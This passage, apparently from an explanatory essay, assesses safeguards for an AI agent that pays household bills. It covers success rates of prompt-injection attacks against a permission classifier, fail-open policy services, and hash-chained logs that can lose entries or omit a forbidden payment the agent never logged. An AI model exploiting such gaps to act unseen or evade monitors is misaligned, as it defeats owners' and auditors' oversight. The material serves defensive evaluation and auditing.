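| Fully independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| Always the same result | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle row divides 720 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, a standard correction for repeated measurements. The test can't show which row is right, because every run had the same result. For a claim about new kinds of attack, the safer bound is about 4%. At that rate, an attacker with 25 unrelated scenarios would have roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one working.

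The same problem affects *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which reports a range of 0 to 0.5% from 750 attacks in only five families. If each family counted as one observation, the upper bound would be 45%. The defence was also a fixed filter on the labelled source of each request, so repeating a request could add little information.

Even the 4% figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt their methods to auto mode itself.

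It also provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Not all the attacks were weak, though, since 19% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, and 5.8% did when OpenAI's own automated reviewer was used.

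Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier more directly. It inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to leak data, into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

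On this held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had worked with, so the rate for unfamiliar attacks may be higher. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks Apollo used, so readers can't calculate an upper bound.

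### Switching off the policy service

Attack tests normally run while every safeguard is working. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open, so that a faulty gate wouldn't block legitimate requests. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a household a faulty gate could let through a 600-euro payment that it should have blocked.

The owner can test how a payment server behaves without the policy service by having the provider stop that service and then sending 1 euro to the listed savings account. The payment would normally go through, so if the server refuses it, the likely reason is the missing policy check.

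Shaw tested Oathpost this way on a larger scale. In one experiment, agents made 17,810 calls through its client software, and in some runs the database, the cache or Oathpost itself crashed. No call ran without a recorded permission if its role was set to enforce the policy and fail closed. By default, however, if Oathpost doesn't answer, the client runs the call anyway and records that it wasn't checked. A customer who never changes that setting gets none of the protection the experiment measured, and may not notice until the service stops.

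Partial failures need tests too. Oathpost keeps running totals in the cache. If the cache fails, it still makes decisions for roles without the strict settings, but treats the totals as zero. In the household, the day's spending would no longer count, and the agent could spend another 150 euros.

Shaw ran everything on one laptop and introduced one fault at a time. The main fault tests used only requests that Oathpost would have allowed, so they don't show whether a forbidden call stays blocked when something breaks. The household's owner should therefore repeat the 501-euro test with the policy service off.

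### Records that may be missing entries

A signature on a decision record shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. Many systems also link the records in a hash chain, where each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The chain alone doesn't show whether the newest entries have been lost, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

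Oathpost saves each record to disk before it answers, and gives no decision if it can't save the record. Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault during 155,946 requests and found exactly one matching record for every decision that a client had received. To check that the test could detect a loss, Shaw then changed the database to confirm records before they were on disk, and crashed it. The records of seven decisions that clients had received disappeared, yet every chain still passed verification.

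The complete chains also contained decisions that clients may never have acted on. In 287 cases the client received no answer, and in 4,548 the answer came after the client's time limit. An "allow" record therefore shows that the policy permitted a payment, not that the payment happened.

A more basic problem is that the party under investigation may write the only record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote the record. When AI models and a panel of people read such records, even the best reader noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made. Comparing the record with a second one, kept outside that software, could reveal what was missing or invented.

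Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a second record is necessary. The agent's log could be identical in two possible Novembers, one in which every payment followed the policy and one in which the agent also made a forbidden payment and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never safely confirm that every payment was allowed. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signatures would be valid in both.

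Zhao therefore asks anyone who makes a claim about an agent to name the policy version, the period, the records needed to settle the claim and who writes those records. For the household, the claim might be that every payment the agent made in November followed version 4 of the policy. The evidence would be the server's log, the approvals from the owner's phone and the bank statement. One forbidden payment would disprove the claim, but confirming it would require evidence on every payment. If a necessary record was missing, the verdict would be "undecidable".

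Receipts from the services that receive the agent's requests can provide this second record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes such receipts but warns that a log could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed records, goes further and promises that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting its operator. That promise can cover only decisions that reached the log, since a payment that bypassed the server would leave no record to verify.

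### The law on agent records

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill on agent records, on 21 July 2026. According to Luitel, it covers agents that act for a user under limited and revocable authority, and would generally require them to keep records in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority and keeping auditable records. It was still a bill when Luitel described it in August 2026, and it imposes no duty unless Congress passes it.

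The EU's AI Act contains a logging rule for high-risk systems, but Zhao notes that it doesn't take effect until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The rule also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### A record of the electricity payment

The household's server writes two entries for the 80-euro electricity bill. It saves the decision before it contacts the bank and adds the outcome afterwards, because changing the earlier entry would break the chain. The fields largely follow *Mandato*, with additions for the program, the retry key and the bank:

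```json
[
  {
    "entry": 412,
    "time": "2026-11-18T10:00:00Z",
    "kind": "decision",
    "bill_reference": "b-7d20c4",
    "agent": "bill-agent-3.2",
    "call": {
      "tool": "pay_bill",
      "payee": "electricity-company",
      "account_hash": "5e0b...",
      "amount": 80,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "invoice": "2026-11"
    },
    "program_measurement": "77d2...",
    "policy": { "version": 4, "hash": "a91c..." },
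    "rules": [
      { "rule": "payee_on_list", "result": "pass" },
      { "rule": "ceiling", "limit": 500, "result": "pass" },
      { "rule": "approval_above_100", "result": "not_needed" },
      { "rule": "total_in_24_hours", "before": 40,
        "after": 120, "limit": 150, "result": "pass" }
    ],
    "decision": "allow",
    "idempotency_key": "c81f0a6e",
    "previous_hash": "e3d8...",
    "signature": "9c41..."
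  },
  {
    "entry": 413,
    "time": "2026-11-18T10:00:03Z",
    "kind": "outcome",
    "decision_entry": 412,
    "outcome": "paid",
    "bank_reference": "PX-20931",
    "previous_hash": "b60f...",
    "signature": "1fa7..."
  }
]
```

The entry contains a hash of the payee's account number, so the provider can show the log to an auditor without revealing the number. The server adds a secret random value before hashing, because somebody could otherwise try possible account numbers until one matched. The owner can see from each rule's result why the payment went through, and the policy's hash identifies the limits in force that morning.

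If the bank hadn't answered, the second entry would have the outcome `unknown`, and the server would add a third once it had the result. A decision with no outcome entry means the server stopped partway, so someone has to look up the payment.

The owner should check that every `paid` entry in the log has a matching payment on the bank statement, and that every payment the agent could have made has a matching log entry. Omissions are easier to find in a statement than in a folder of receipts, because the statement's transactions have to add up to the change in the balance. If 160 euros left the account but the log contains only one payment of 80, either a payment bypassed the server or the log has lost an entry.
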